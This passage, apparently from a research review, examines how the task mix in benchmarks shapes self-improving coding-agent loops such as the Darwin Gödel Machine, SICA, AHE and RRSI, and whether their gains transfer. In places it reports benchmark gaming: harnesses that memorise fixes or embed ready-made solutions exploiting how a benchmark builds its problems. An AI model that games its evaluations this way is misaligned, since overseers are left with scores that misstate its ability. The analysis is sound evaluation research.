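Benchmarks made up only of questions have the same problem, though it often isn't apparent from their names. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 language-model benchmarks with about 839,000 items in ten languages. A small language model labels each item by subject, by the skill it needs and by whether it concerns a particular culture. For 65.1% of the English items, the subject label falls outside the subjects the benchmark's makers advertised. For example, ToolBench, a test of using software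 tools, contains questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters. The labelling model gets about 13% of subjects wrong on checked items, which could explain some of the mismatch but hardly most of it.

Tests meant to measure the same thing can cover very different mixes of subjects. Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own questions, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, are both used to measure general ability. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the first and more than half of the second. MixEval's makers built it to match what real users ask, but it is also more than half humanities and social science, about twice the share in the questions Chatbot Arena's users typed. The Korean counterpart of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a model that does worse on it than on the English exam may be worse at science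 rather than at Korean.

BenchHub's developers then tested 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to find out how much the mix matters. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 29.5% ranked in the opposite order on science questions than on questions about art and sports. In another experiment, the researchers built sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and with the subject mix of MixEval or of Chatbot Arena. They repeated this 100 times. A model's accuracy on the English questions varied by an average of 3.4 percentage points depending on the method. In 53.3% of the comparisons between two methods, the model's typical rank changed by more than chance would explain.

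Many of these changes are modest. When the researchers assembled a test for a legal chatbot, the two best models on a balanced test swapped places, while for a guide to traditional Korean art the top two stayed the same. But a self-improvement loop usually chooses between versions with very similar totals, where a small change can alter the choice. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy was within five points, the median difference was 1.24 points overall and 4.70 points within subjects. If two versions of an agent differ in the same way, the mix of questions may well determine which one the loop keeps.

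### Why tests collect where answers are easy to check

Wang and colleagues blame the skew on "methodological convenience". Benchmark builders favour fields where they can state a task in a few sentences and check the result automatically. A bug report describes the fault, and a program can run the repaired software to see if it works. A manager's decision to close a branch office may take years to judge, and even then people may disagree.

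The explanation is plausible, and it fits Bean and colleagues' finding that about four in five benchmarks rely at least partly on exact matches with a reference answer. But Wang and colleagues infer it from the pattern. They did not measure how easily each field's work can be checked and compare that with the number of tests.

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks benchmarks cover, either. Mercor found that benchmarks heavily cover lawyers' tasks but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. Yet it is surely easier to check whether a clerk has filed a document correctly than whether a lawyer has given good advice. Prestige and pay probably matter too, and so does familiarity, since the people who build agent benchmarks tend to know a lot about programming and little about running a court office.

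Developers of a self-improvement loop have an even stronger reason to want tasks that a program can check, because the loop must score every version it tries. They are therefore likely to reproduce the skew even if they never use a public benchmark. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, doubts that the skew will hold AI back for long. He argues that ease of checking is a matter of degree, that harder-to-check skills are only a couple of years behind, and that what models learn on checkable tasks carries over to the rest. If he is right, a skewed suite delays progress on the neglected work but doesn't prevent it.

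### Is software skill useful everywhere?

Wang and colleagues argue that general programming tests miss much of what is particular to other fields. They accept that software is a tool for nearly every trade, and that an agent that writes good code can also analyse a company's accounts or sort an office's records.

How far the reply succeeds depends on transfer, as it did for the coding agent. Suppose 45% of a suite is computing, as in the pooled benchmarks, but the developers want an agent that serves the whole workforce in proportion to employment, which would give computing a weight of 7.6%. If progress on computing doesn't transfer at all, performance weighted by employment rises about a sixth as much as the suite score. If each point on computing brings half a point on everything else, it rises about three-quarters as much, so the reply is mostly right and the skew does fairly little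 harm. A single rate of transfer is a simplification, though, since better programming presumably helps with bookkeeping more than with calming an angry customer.

Few developers want an agent for the whole workforce. A company that sells a programming assistant has good reason to test mostly programming, and the national job market is the wrong standard for its tests. The mismatch that Wang and colleagues found becomes a problem when developers treat success on these benchmarks as progress on work in general.

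### Test items, effort and ability

Wang and colleagues measure development effort by the number of benchmark examples, which is a rough measure because it ignores how often the examples are used. A few hundred tasks that every laboratory runs each week will shape agents more than 12,000 tasks that nobody runs. SWE-bench, a popular test of fixing bugs in real software projects, contributes 300 tasks to the sample, the same number as WebShop.

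Much of the effort is also private. On its sales page, *Off-the-shelf data*, Mercor offers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields, written by practising lawyers, senior engineers and others, and says that the top AI laboratories use the same datasets. This one supplier's stock is more than two-thirds the size of all 43 public benchmarks combined. Laboratories could be putting a lot of work into law or management that neither map shows.

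Models may also be able to do work that benchmarks rarely test. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), a study for Mercor, 12 junior accountants attempted simplified tasks from the company's recent accounting benchmark and averaged about 37%. GPT-4o scored near zero, but o3, which OpenAI released in spring 2025, scored higher than the accountants. GPT-5 reached about 69%, and the best recent models score at or near 100%. The makers of the older models could hardly have tuned them on a benchmark that came out later, so the skill must have come from somewhere else, perhaps general training or private accounting data. The study is small and was run by the seller of the benchmark, but the choice of accountants can't explain such a large rise in the models' scores.

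Agents can still struggle in fields that benchmarks cover heavily, such as software engineering. Wang and colleagues broke records of agents' work into steps and found that success in that field fell sharply as tasks required more steps. Most benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of professional work outside programming, including GDPval. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that an agent could take over a whole job.

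## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent's harness is software, so an agent that can repair programs can also edit its own harness. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-improvement loop on this idea and ran it on two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real problems from Python projects. Polyglot contains short exercises in six programming languages, and most require writing a solution from scratch in a single file. The loop changes only the harness, not the underlying language model.

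### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The loop begins with a deliberately simple agent that has one tool for running commands and another that can only display or overwrite a whole file. Over 80 rounds, agents produce modified copies of themselves, and every copy that still runs and can edit code goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The score matters when the loop chooses which agent to modify next. An agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children gets the weight

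$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of all the weights. An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that scores 20%. Once the stronger agent has four children, its weight drops to 0.1, and the loop tries other agents more often.

This method can keep changes that lower the score. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents. A version of the loop that always branched from the top scorer reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the original.

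To come up with a change, OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task that the agent failed, along with the attempted fix and the hidden tests. It then proposes one improvement, worded as a request to a programmer, and the agent makes the change to its own code. The researchers told o1 to suggest only improvements that would work on any project, and they found no edits that hard-coded answers, but the failures given to o1 all come from the benchmark.

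Because testing is expensive, the loop tests agents in stages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A new agent first attempts ten tasks, and if it shows that it can edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, it attempts another 140 only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and is one of the two best agents in the archive.

On SWE-bench, the original agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in development, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on all 225 Polyglot tasks it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. If the agent matched its earlier score on those 50, its score on the other 175 rose by about 14 points, compared with 24 on the development tasks. Some of the development gain was therefore probably selection noise or a fit to particular tasks. SWE-bench had no such check, because the loop had used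 the tasks behind the 50.0% score.

### What SWE-bench Verified contains

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in 2024, after people reviewed part of the original SWE-bench to remove faulty tasks. In each task, the agent gets a project as it stood before a past repair, plus the report that described the problem. A fix succeeds if it passes the tests that came with the real repair and doesn't break what already worked.

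| Project | Purpose | Full benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine, all stages | First two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | websites | 231 | 153 | 35 |
| SymPy | symbolic mathematics | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Sphinx | documentation | 44 | 25 | 25 |
| Matplotlib | charts | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Astropy | astronomy | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| xarray | labelled data tables | 22 | 0 | 0 |
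| pytest | software testing | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Pylint | code checking | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests | web requests | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Seaborn | statistical charts | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flask | websites | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 500 | 200 | 60 |

Django supplies 46% of the full benchmark but 77% of the tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine used, and nine of the benchmark's twelve projects supply none of those tasks. The first ten tasks all come from Django. The next 50, half from Django and half from Sphinx, are a public selection that Zhang and colleagues describe as representative of the whole benchmark. They may be representative in difficulty, but not in their mix of projects. The remaining 140 are in alphabetical order and stop partway through Django, which suggests that the researchers took them from the top of the list.

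Even a representative sample would have left out most of what software developers do. Every task is in Python and starts from a problem that someone has already described. The agent never has to review a colleague's code, design a new program from scratch or find out what a customer wants. It may write tests, but it gets no credit for them, and a clumsy fix that passes scores the same as an elegant one.

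OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of flawed tasks and memorised solutions, not its mix of tasks. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found serious flaws in about 59%, such as tests that rejected working fixes. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original solutions or task details from memory, so a higher score might not mean greater skill. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. Faulty tests are probably the worse problem for a loop that changes only the harness, because memorised solutions raise the scores of old and new agents alike as long as both use the same model.

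### Which changes serve coding and which serve the test

Most of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent would help with almost any programming. The agent became able to view a chosen range of lines, replace one piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and summarise the earlier part of a conversation that had grown too long for the model. The details of such tools matter, since two agents in the archive with different versions of finer editing scored 23.3% and 40.5%.

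One early edit fits the benchmark more closely. It checks whether the agent has changed anything besides test files and, if not, makes the agent try again. This catches a real failure on SWE-bench, where a task requires a repair to the main code. But programmers often want only new tests. Given such a request, an agent with this check would reject a correct answer and start over with an instruction to change the main source files as well. If the suite had included some test-writing tasks, they would have counted against the edit.

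A later group of edits makes the agent write up to three fixes, run the project's tests on each and submit the best. This is sound practice if the project has good tests, as SWE-bench projects generally do, but it uses more computing, which the benchmark score doesn't measure. The best Polyglot agent has a similar routine, with code for reading test results from several programming languages.

### Did the gains carry over?

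Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with other models and on the other benchmark:

| Agent evolved on | Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
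| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored nearly as high on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which is strong evidence that a narrow suite can produce broader skill. Each point gained on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score by about half a point.

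The Polyglot agent did less well elsewhere. For each point it gained on the full Polyglot benchmark, it gained only about a quarter of a point on SWE-bench. With the two Claude models, it solved about three more of the 225 Polyglot exercises than the original agent. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but a difference of three exercises could easily be luck.

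They also ran the loop on Polyglot's Python exercises alone, which is close to a controlled test of task mix. The Python-only agent was slightly better at Python and worse at the other languages than the agent evolved on all the languages, as one would expect from the change in mix. The effect was modest, though, and the Python-only agent still far outperformed the original agent in languages it had not been evolved on.

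### SICA: counting time and money

The loop of Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, includes speed and cost in the score. In each round, the best version so far of their agent, SICA, studies the archive and writes the next version. "Best" means the highest utility,

$$U=0.5\,p+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right)+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right),$$

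where $p$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost per task in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. If the agent runs out of time on a task, its utility there is halved. An extra dollar per task, or an extra 30 seconds, therefore offsets five percentage points of accuracy.

This formula would make the Darwin Gödel Machine's practice of writing three fixes very hard to justify. SICA's first version took 130 seconds and cost $1.91 per task on average. Tripling both would cancel out a gain of about 47 points in accuracy, even before the penalty for running out of time.

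SICA's suite was also more varied. It combined 50 SWE-bench tasks and 50 questions from LiveCodeBench, a test that resembles competitive programming, with two sets of exercises that the researchers built. In one set, the agent has to edit a file to match a target version, and in the other it has to find where a project defines a given name.

| Task type | First version | After 15 rounds | Best in any round |
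|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 51% | 53% |
| File editing | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Finding definitions | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65% | 71% | 71% |

Most of the progress was on SWE-bench. The LiveCodeBench gain was three questions out of 50, and that score had dropped as low as 54% in earlier rounds. As SICA became more accurate, its average cost fell to $1.70 and its average time to about 115 seconds. Scores still varied widely between rounds. On SWE-bench, the score fell from 44% to 27% in one version and rose to 53% in the next.

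In the ninth round, SICA built a tool that finds definitions by analysing the structure of the code. Robeyns and colleagues say this may have exploited the fact that their benchmarks were mostly in Python. The SWE-bench tasks and both home-made sets of exercises came from Python projects. A tool of this kind that handles only Python would not help with a Java program.

Including a task type in the suite does not guarantee progress on it. In a separate run, Robeyns and colleagues included questions from the AIME and from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and found little improvement. The agent mostly passed the questions to o3-mini, which could already answer most of them. It averaged 76% across the two sets, below the 87% and 79% that o3-mini scores alone at its highest setting. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some reasoning aids that the loop added interrupted o3-mini's reasoning.

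### The Mendel Gödel Machine

A single failure is weak evidence of what is wrong with an agent, because it may come from a general weakness or from a quirk of one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases most edits on comparisons. When the records allow it, 45% of edits come from comparing one agent's runs on two tasks, 45% from comparing two agents from different branches of the archive on the same task, and the remaining 10% from a single failure.

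The researchers ran the loop on 60 Polyglot tasks with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 200 task attempts. The score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a rival method that learns from single failures, reached 77.9% with the same budget. Liu and colleagues' best agent solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full Polyglot benchmark, or 93.3%, so the gain did not shrink on tasks outside the original 60, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

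The agent's new procedure suits Polyglot very well. Before writing any code, the agent reads the tests and the unfinished program and lists the exact names, inputs and error messages the solution needs. It then writes the solution, checks it against the list and runs the tests, with up to five rounds of repairs. These steps are sensible when a full set of tests is available. But the agent's instructions also forbid it to invent new interfaces, which would be a problem when the task is to design one.

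Liu and colleagues tested the agent, without further changes, on 60 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine languages, none of them Python:

| Test | Original agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on the two tests, while the rival agent lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and gained 1.6 on the other. Both agents were developed on the same tasks, so the task mix alone did not determine how narrow the improvement would be. How the improver uses the failures seems to matter too.

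The samples are small, however. The rival's loss of two tasks out of 60 is very weak evidence. The Mendel agent's gains of six and eight tasks are more convincing together than separately. The transfer test also has its own task mix. The researchers had ChatGPT pick the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and a quarter of them come from one email program, Tutanota.

In a second experiment, the loop ran on the same 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks as the early stages of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. One edit adds a routine for tracing errors in docstrings (explanatory notes inside code) and in autodoc, a part of Sphinx that turns those notes into documentation. Such errors are a small part of programming in general, but Sphinx makes up 42% of these 60 tasks and only 9% of the full benchmark, so the routine looks like a direct product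 of the task mix. Liu and colleagues emphasise the more general habit behind it of tracing a failing test to the responsible code before editing anything.

### A coding score as a measure of self-editing

An agent that edits its own harness is doing a coding task, so a coding benchmark also indirectly measures how well the agent will carry out its next self-edit. A change that makes the agent better at coding may also help it make further changes to itself.

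The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that later agents are better editors. When the original agent made all the edits, the best SWE-bench score was 39.0% and 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 50.0% and 51.3% for the full system. But this compares only one run of each, and the full system's run cost more than twice as much. Three runs of the full loop on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Those runs show that the gains on the development tasks are repeatable, but they don't show whether later agents edit better.

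A cleaner test would give an early agent and a late agent the same program to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four made this comparison. Of the 90 self-improvement studies in their census, 22% independently checked the results of two or more repeats of the whole loop.

Even in coding, editing oneself takes a slightly different skill from solving tasks, because the agent must first work out why it failed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 makes this diagnosis, and the agent can't change how it is done. Liu and colleagues argue that diagnosis depends more on general reasoning than on coding skill, noting that a larger model specialised for coding ended at only 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified with their method. But that model started at 33.3%, so it gained 8.4 points, compared with 10.0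 for the general model. The difference is one task in 60, which is weak evidence for their argument.

Outside coding, getting better at the tasks may not make an agent any better at improving itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the example of poetry, where an agent that learns to write better poems doesn't thereby get better at modifying its own code. A suite of poetry tasks would not directly score self-editing, so the loop could keep agents that write excellent poems but are very bad at improving themselves.

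They address this by putting two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent modifies the program, including its own part of it. The meta agent receives the code and the results of earlier tests and decides what to change, which removes the fixed step in which o1 chose the improvement. The rest of the loop works much as before, with an archive and a preference for parents that score well and have few working children.

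Zhang and colleagues tried the system on coding, reviewing research papers, designing reward functions for robots and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. It improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, although nobody had tailored it to coding. It clearly outperformed the Darwin Gödel Machine on held-out tasks in paper review and robotics, except when researchers had customised the Darwin Gödel Machine for the field.

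Some of the features the meta agents learned to add, such as a lasting memory and a record of how each version had performed, were also useful in other fields. Hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics were good at producing graders for mathematics, a field they had not worked on. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately, nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is better evidence of a general ability to improve than a higher coding score would be, though the researchers say it does not yet show self-accelerating progress.

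Making the meta agent editable does not correct the mix of tasks. In the main experiments, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed, and the score measures only the task agent's work, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper. Selecting agents on those predictions does not reward them for writing comments that would help the paper's authors.

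## Agent harnesses tuned on one set of tasks and tested on others

A harness can score higher on its development tasks and still fail on other tasks for two reasons. It may overfit to the particular tasks, for instance by storing the exact command that solved one of them. It may also overfit to the type of task, and only this second problem is an effect of the suite's composition. For example, a harness tuned on bug reports may handle new ones well but get worse at writing tests.

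To tell them apart, we need scores on development, held-out and out-of-distribution tasks. If a gain remains on the held-out tasks but not on the out-of-distribution ones, that suggests the harness was fitted to the type of task. Several experiments from 2026 include at least some of these scores, and they keep the language model fixed so that only the harness changes.

### No gain on new command-line tasks

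Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), a method in which one agent works out why earlier attempts failed and another edits the harness. They switched off the part of AHE that searches online for ready-made harnesses, and started from a harness whose only tool runs commands.

AHE ran for five rounds on 45 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Results on another ten determined which version was kept, and the remaining 34 formed the test set.

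| Model | Original harness, test tasks | Evolved harness, test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Ten rounds instead of five did not help. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 63.0%.

Each model made only 68 attempts, two on each of 34 tasks. The changes for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini therefore amount to about one attempt each, and the test could easily have missed a true average gain of three or four points.

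Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, meaning that the edits are shortcuts for particular tasks. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the gain is small. When they evolved and tested a harness on the same 89 tasks, the success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain that could fail to carry over to other tasks. Their examples of memorised fixes, such as an instruction to install a particular version of the proof-checking program Coq, come from a variant that edits the harness separately for each task. When AHE edited one harness for all tasks, it mostly added general advice, such as copying fragile files before changing them. The experiment also used only one type of task, so it can't show an effect of task type.

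Repeated attempts at each task make better use of the computing than AHE does. If the model attempts each task five times and selects one answer itself, the average score rises from 68.2% to 72.3%, while AHE ends at 67.4%. If the benchmark's own tests select the answer, at least one of five separate attempts succeeds on 82.0% of tasks, compared with 79.0% for AHE's five rounds. However, repeated attempts require five times as much computing on every future task, whereas a better harness would keep improving results without them. AHE has this advantage only if its gains carry over to new tasks.

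Other methods have also improved performance on new Terminal-Bench tasks. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) developed harnesses on a mixture of five benchmarks. The three models that improved on held-out tasks all improved most on Terminal-Bench.

### Games, where fitting one task is the aim

Wang and colleagues had much more success with long computer games, but there the aim was different. Each game got its own harness, which the agent revised as it played. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games without instructions, the agent has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. The score for each level is

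$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of actions taken, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person earns a quarter of the credit. With a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Terra 21.1. When the agents could rewrite their harnesses, the averages rose to 77.5 and 38.2. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were smaller, at 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

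Much of the benefit came from tools that the agents wrote and used about ten times each. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols that it kept misreading. When it could edit only its notes, it was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to compare the symbols and won the game in 256 actions.

Nobody tried a harness built for one game on another, so these gains don't show transfer. That isn't a problem if the harness is meant to win that one game, because the development score then measures the right thing and a close fit is what the developers want. The comparison slightly favors the evolved harnesses, because the limit of 2,000 actions per game did not count the computing used for thinking and writing tools.

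### Gains that stopped at legal work

In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured all three scores for five methods, including their own, regularized recursive self-improvement (RRSI). In statistics, regularization means constraining a model so that it doesn't fit its data too closely. RRSI constrains the edits a loop may make. The other four methods included AHE and Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses before writing a new one.

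Each method developed a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work in which the agent reads a folder of documents and produces new ones. Another 40 Harvey LAB tasks were held out. The out-of-distribution tasks came from JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents, three benchmarks of professional work.

| Method | Development tasks (legal) | Held-out tasks (legal) | Average of three other benchmarks |
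|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five methods gained between 1.6 and 2.3 points on new legal tasks, so they had learned more than the answers to particular items. Outside legal work, Meta-Harness still gained 0.9 points, HarnessX gained nothing, and the other two rivals ended below their starting point. This drop outside legal work is an effect of task type, if "type" includes the format of the work and how it is graded.

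The contents of the harnesses may explain these results. TTHE's had gained about 8,500 words of instructions, of which roughly 1,000 apply only to documents with tracked changes, which are common in legal work. On other work, those instructions take up the model's attention without helping. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word working method that begins by telling the agent it will be graded against a strict rubric. RRSI had accepted only four edits. One makes the agent re-check the coverage and depth of its work before finishing. The other three add checks that read the finished file and report faults, such as a figure from the source documents that is missing from the output.

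Xia and colleagues did not remove the legal instructions to see whether the scores recovered, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The grading advice may have carried over slightly to similar graders. Meta-Harness gained 1.1 points on JobBench and 1.5 on APEX-Agents, which also use rubrics, but only 0.3 on GDPval, where judges compare the agent's work with a human expert's. Differences this small could be due to chance.

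RRSI had the smallest gain on the development tasks and the largest gain on tasks outside that set. Among the other four methods, Meta-Harness had the largest gain on both sets of tasks and HarnessX the second largest. Xia and colleagues write that the ranking inverts out of distribution, but this is true only of RRSI. A small development gain is therefore not in itself a sign of good transfer.

RRSI's own result looks repeatable. A second complete run gave an outside average of 43.7, though the repeat did not cover the rival methods. In engineering design, where simulations do the grading, a harness developed on one benchmark also raised the score on another, from 17.7 to 22.0. Gains carried over less in programming. With Claude Opus 4.8, RRSI gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench, its development benchmark, and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it gained 14.1 and 2.2. No Terminal-Bench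 tasks were held out, so we can't tell from the programming results whether the larger gains there came from fitting those particular tasks or that type of task.

### How RRSI restrains the loop

Some of RRSI's constraints apply before the loop tests a change. The number of separate edits in one proposal has a limit that falls over the run,

$$b_t=b_{\min}+(b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

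rounded to a whole number, where $t$ is the current round and $T$ the total. In the legal run of 20 rounds, the limit fell from three edits to two halfway through and one at the end. Early proposals can combine several ideas, while later ones make it clear which edit caused a gain. The improver also sees a record of earlier edits and their results, and if three rounds pass without real progress, it must try a part of the harness it has not touched before.

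A second model then reads the code of each proposed change before testing and rejects any change that contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.

Other constraints apply after testing. Xia and colleagues first ran the unchanged harness repeatedly to see how much its score varies by chance. On Terminal-Bench, the variation was about three passes in 178 attempts. A new version can't fall below the best score so far by more than this margin. If it gains more than the margin, its extra cost must satisfy

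$$\Delta C\le\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta S,$$

where $\Delta C$ is the relative increase in the text the model processes and $\Delta S$ is the gain in score. On Terminal-Bench, this worked out as a base allowance of 10% plus 25% for each extra pass. One early change gained seven passes, which allowed it to cost up to 185% more. It cost 130% more, and the loop accepted it. A similar change gained three passes, no more than chance might produce, and cost 26% more, so the loop rejected it. (Gains within the margin face a separate rule that favours lower cost or a new kind of component.) Finally, the improver receives a list of components that have brought no recent gain, with instructions to remove them.

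When Xia and colleagues removed all of these constraints, the score on the legal development tasks rose from 90.5 to 92.8, but the average on other professional work fell from 43.6 to 40.3. The two versions were only 0.3 points apart on the held-out legal tasks, so a developer who relied on that score would have seen almost no difference between them, even though the constrained harness improved other professional work by 3.9 points and the unconstrained one by 0.6.

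Testing on held-out tasks can fail to reveal even crude overfitting to a benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes harnesses that scored almost perfectly on a mathematical test set, even though the researchers had held several of its problem types out of development. The harnesses contained ready-made solutions that exploited how the benchmark constructs its problems, and the most extreme ones no longer called the language model. The analysis attributes 89% of the gain to overfitting.

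### Why strong agents have more to lose

RRSI did less well when another group tested it. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested them on 113 programming tasks from a different benchmark, DeepSWE. The original harness solved 73.2%. RRSI raised this by 0.3 points, Meta-Harness lowered it by 4.1, and the group's own method raised it by 3.2. The group was promoting its own method, but the result is still a reason not to assume that RRSI's constraints work everywhere.

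The study also explains how a harness can fix many failures and still make an agent worse. If the agent starts with a success rate of $p_0$, and the new harness rescues a share $r$ of its failures and spoils a share $q$ of its successes, the net change is

$$\Delta=(1-p_0)\,r-p_0\,q.$$

By the study's figures, Meta-Harness turned about 47% of the agent's failures into successes and about 23% of its successes into failures. But the agent started with nearly three times as many successes as failures, so its success rate fell. At the same rates, an agent that started at 50% would have gained 12 percentage points. Some of the changes in both directions are surely due to chance.

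Meta-Harness also lowered scores when *Harmony Harness* (2026) moved it between two secure-programming benchmarks. The harness developed on the first benchmark lowered the score on the second from 46.7% to 36.7%, and the harness developed on the second lowered the score on the first from 42.9% to 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 30 and 28 tasks, so the losses may be as small as three tasks and one task. A version that kept general lessons separate from benchmark-specific ones, and loaded only the general lessons on the new benchmark, gained 23.3 and 14.2 points.

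### From fixing bugs to writing tests

A suite can also change over time, as when a company first wants its agent to fix bugs and later wants it to write tests. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) developed harnesses on one kind of programming task, continued developing them on another, and then tested them on the first kind. They used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs), 50 from SWT-Bench (writing a test that exposes a reported bug) and 30 from FeatureBench (adding a new feature). DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the tasks and edited the harness.

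In the first stage, AHE raised the bug-fixing score from 82.0% to 96.0%, and Meta-Harness raised it to 94.0%. Both raised the test-writing score from 82.0% to 100.0%. These scores come from the same tasks that guided the edits, and Zhao and colleagues kept the best version from several rounds, so the gains may be partly due to overfitting and luck.

The later losses are far too large to come only from losing a fit to particular bugs, which would have returned the agents to about 82%, where they started. After five rounds on test writing, AHE's agent fixed none of the 50 bugs and Meta-Harness's agent had lost 98% of its score. After five rounds on new features, AHE's agent had lost 29% of its bug-fixing score, and Meta-Harness's had fallen from 94.0% to 32.0%. The effect of task type is clear, and it is extreme because the first type of task had no weight in the second stage's score.

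The cause was often that the two tasks needed directly contradictory rules. The harness developed on test writing rejects the agent's work before submission if the agent has changed anything other than test files. This rule suits test writing but makes it impossible to fix a bug. The harness developed on bug fixing reversed the check, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's edit that sends the agent back to work if it has changed only test files.

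Zhao and colleagues then added one conflicting edit at a time to AHE's best bug-fixing harness:

| Added edit | Bugs fixed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 246 seconds |
| Only test files may change | 0.0% | 416 seconds |
| Working procedure for new features | 66.0% | 822 seconds |
| Time-management rules for new features | 96.0% | 440 seconds |

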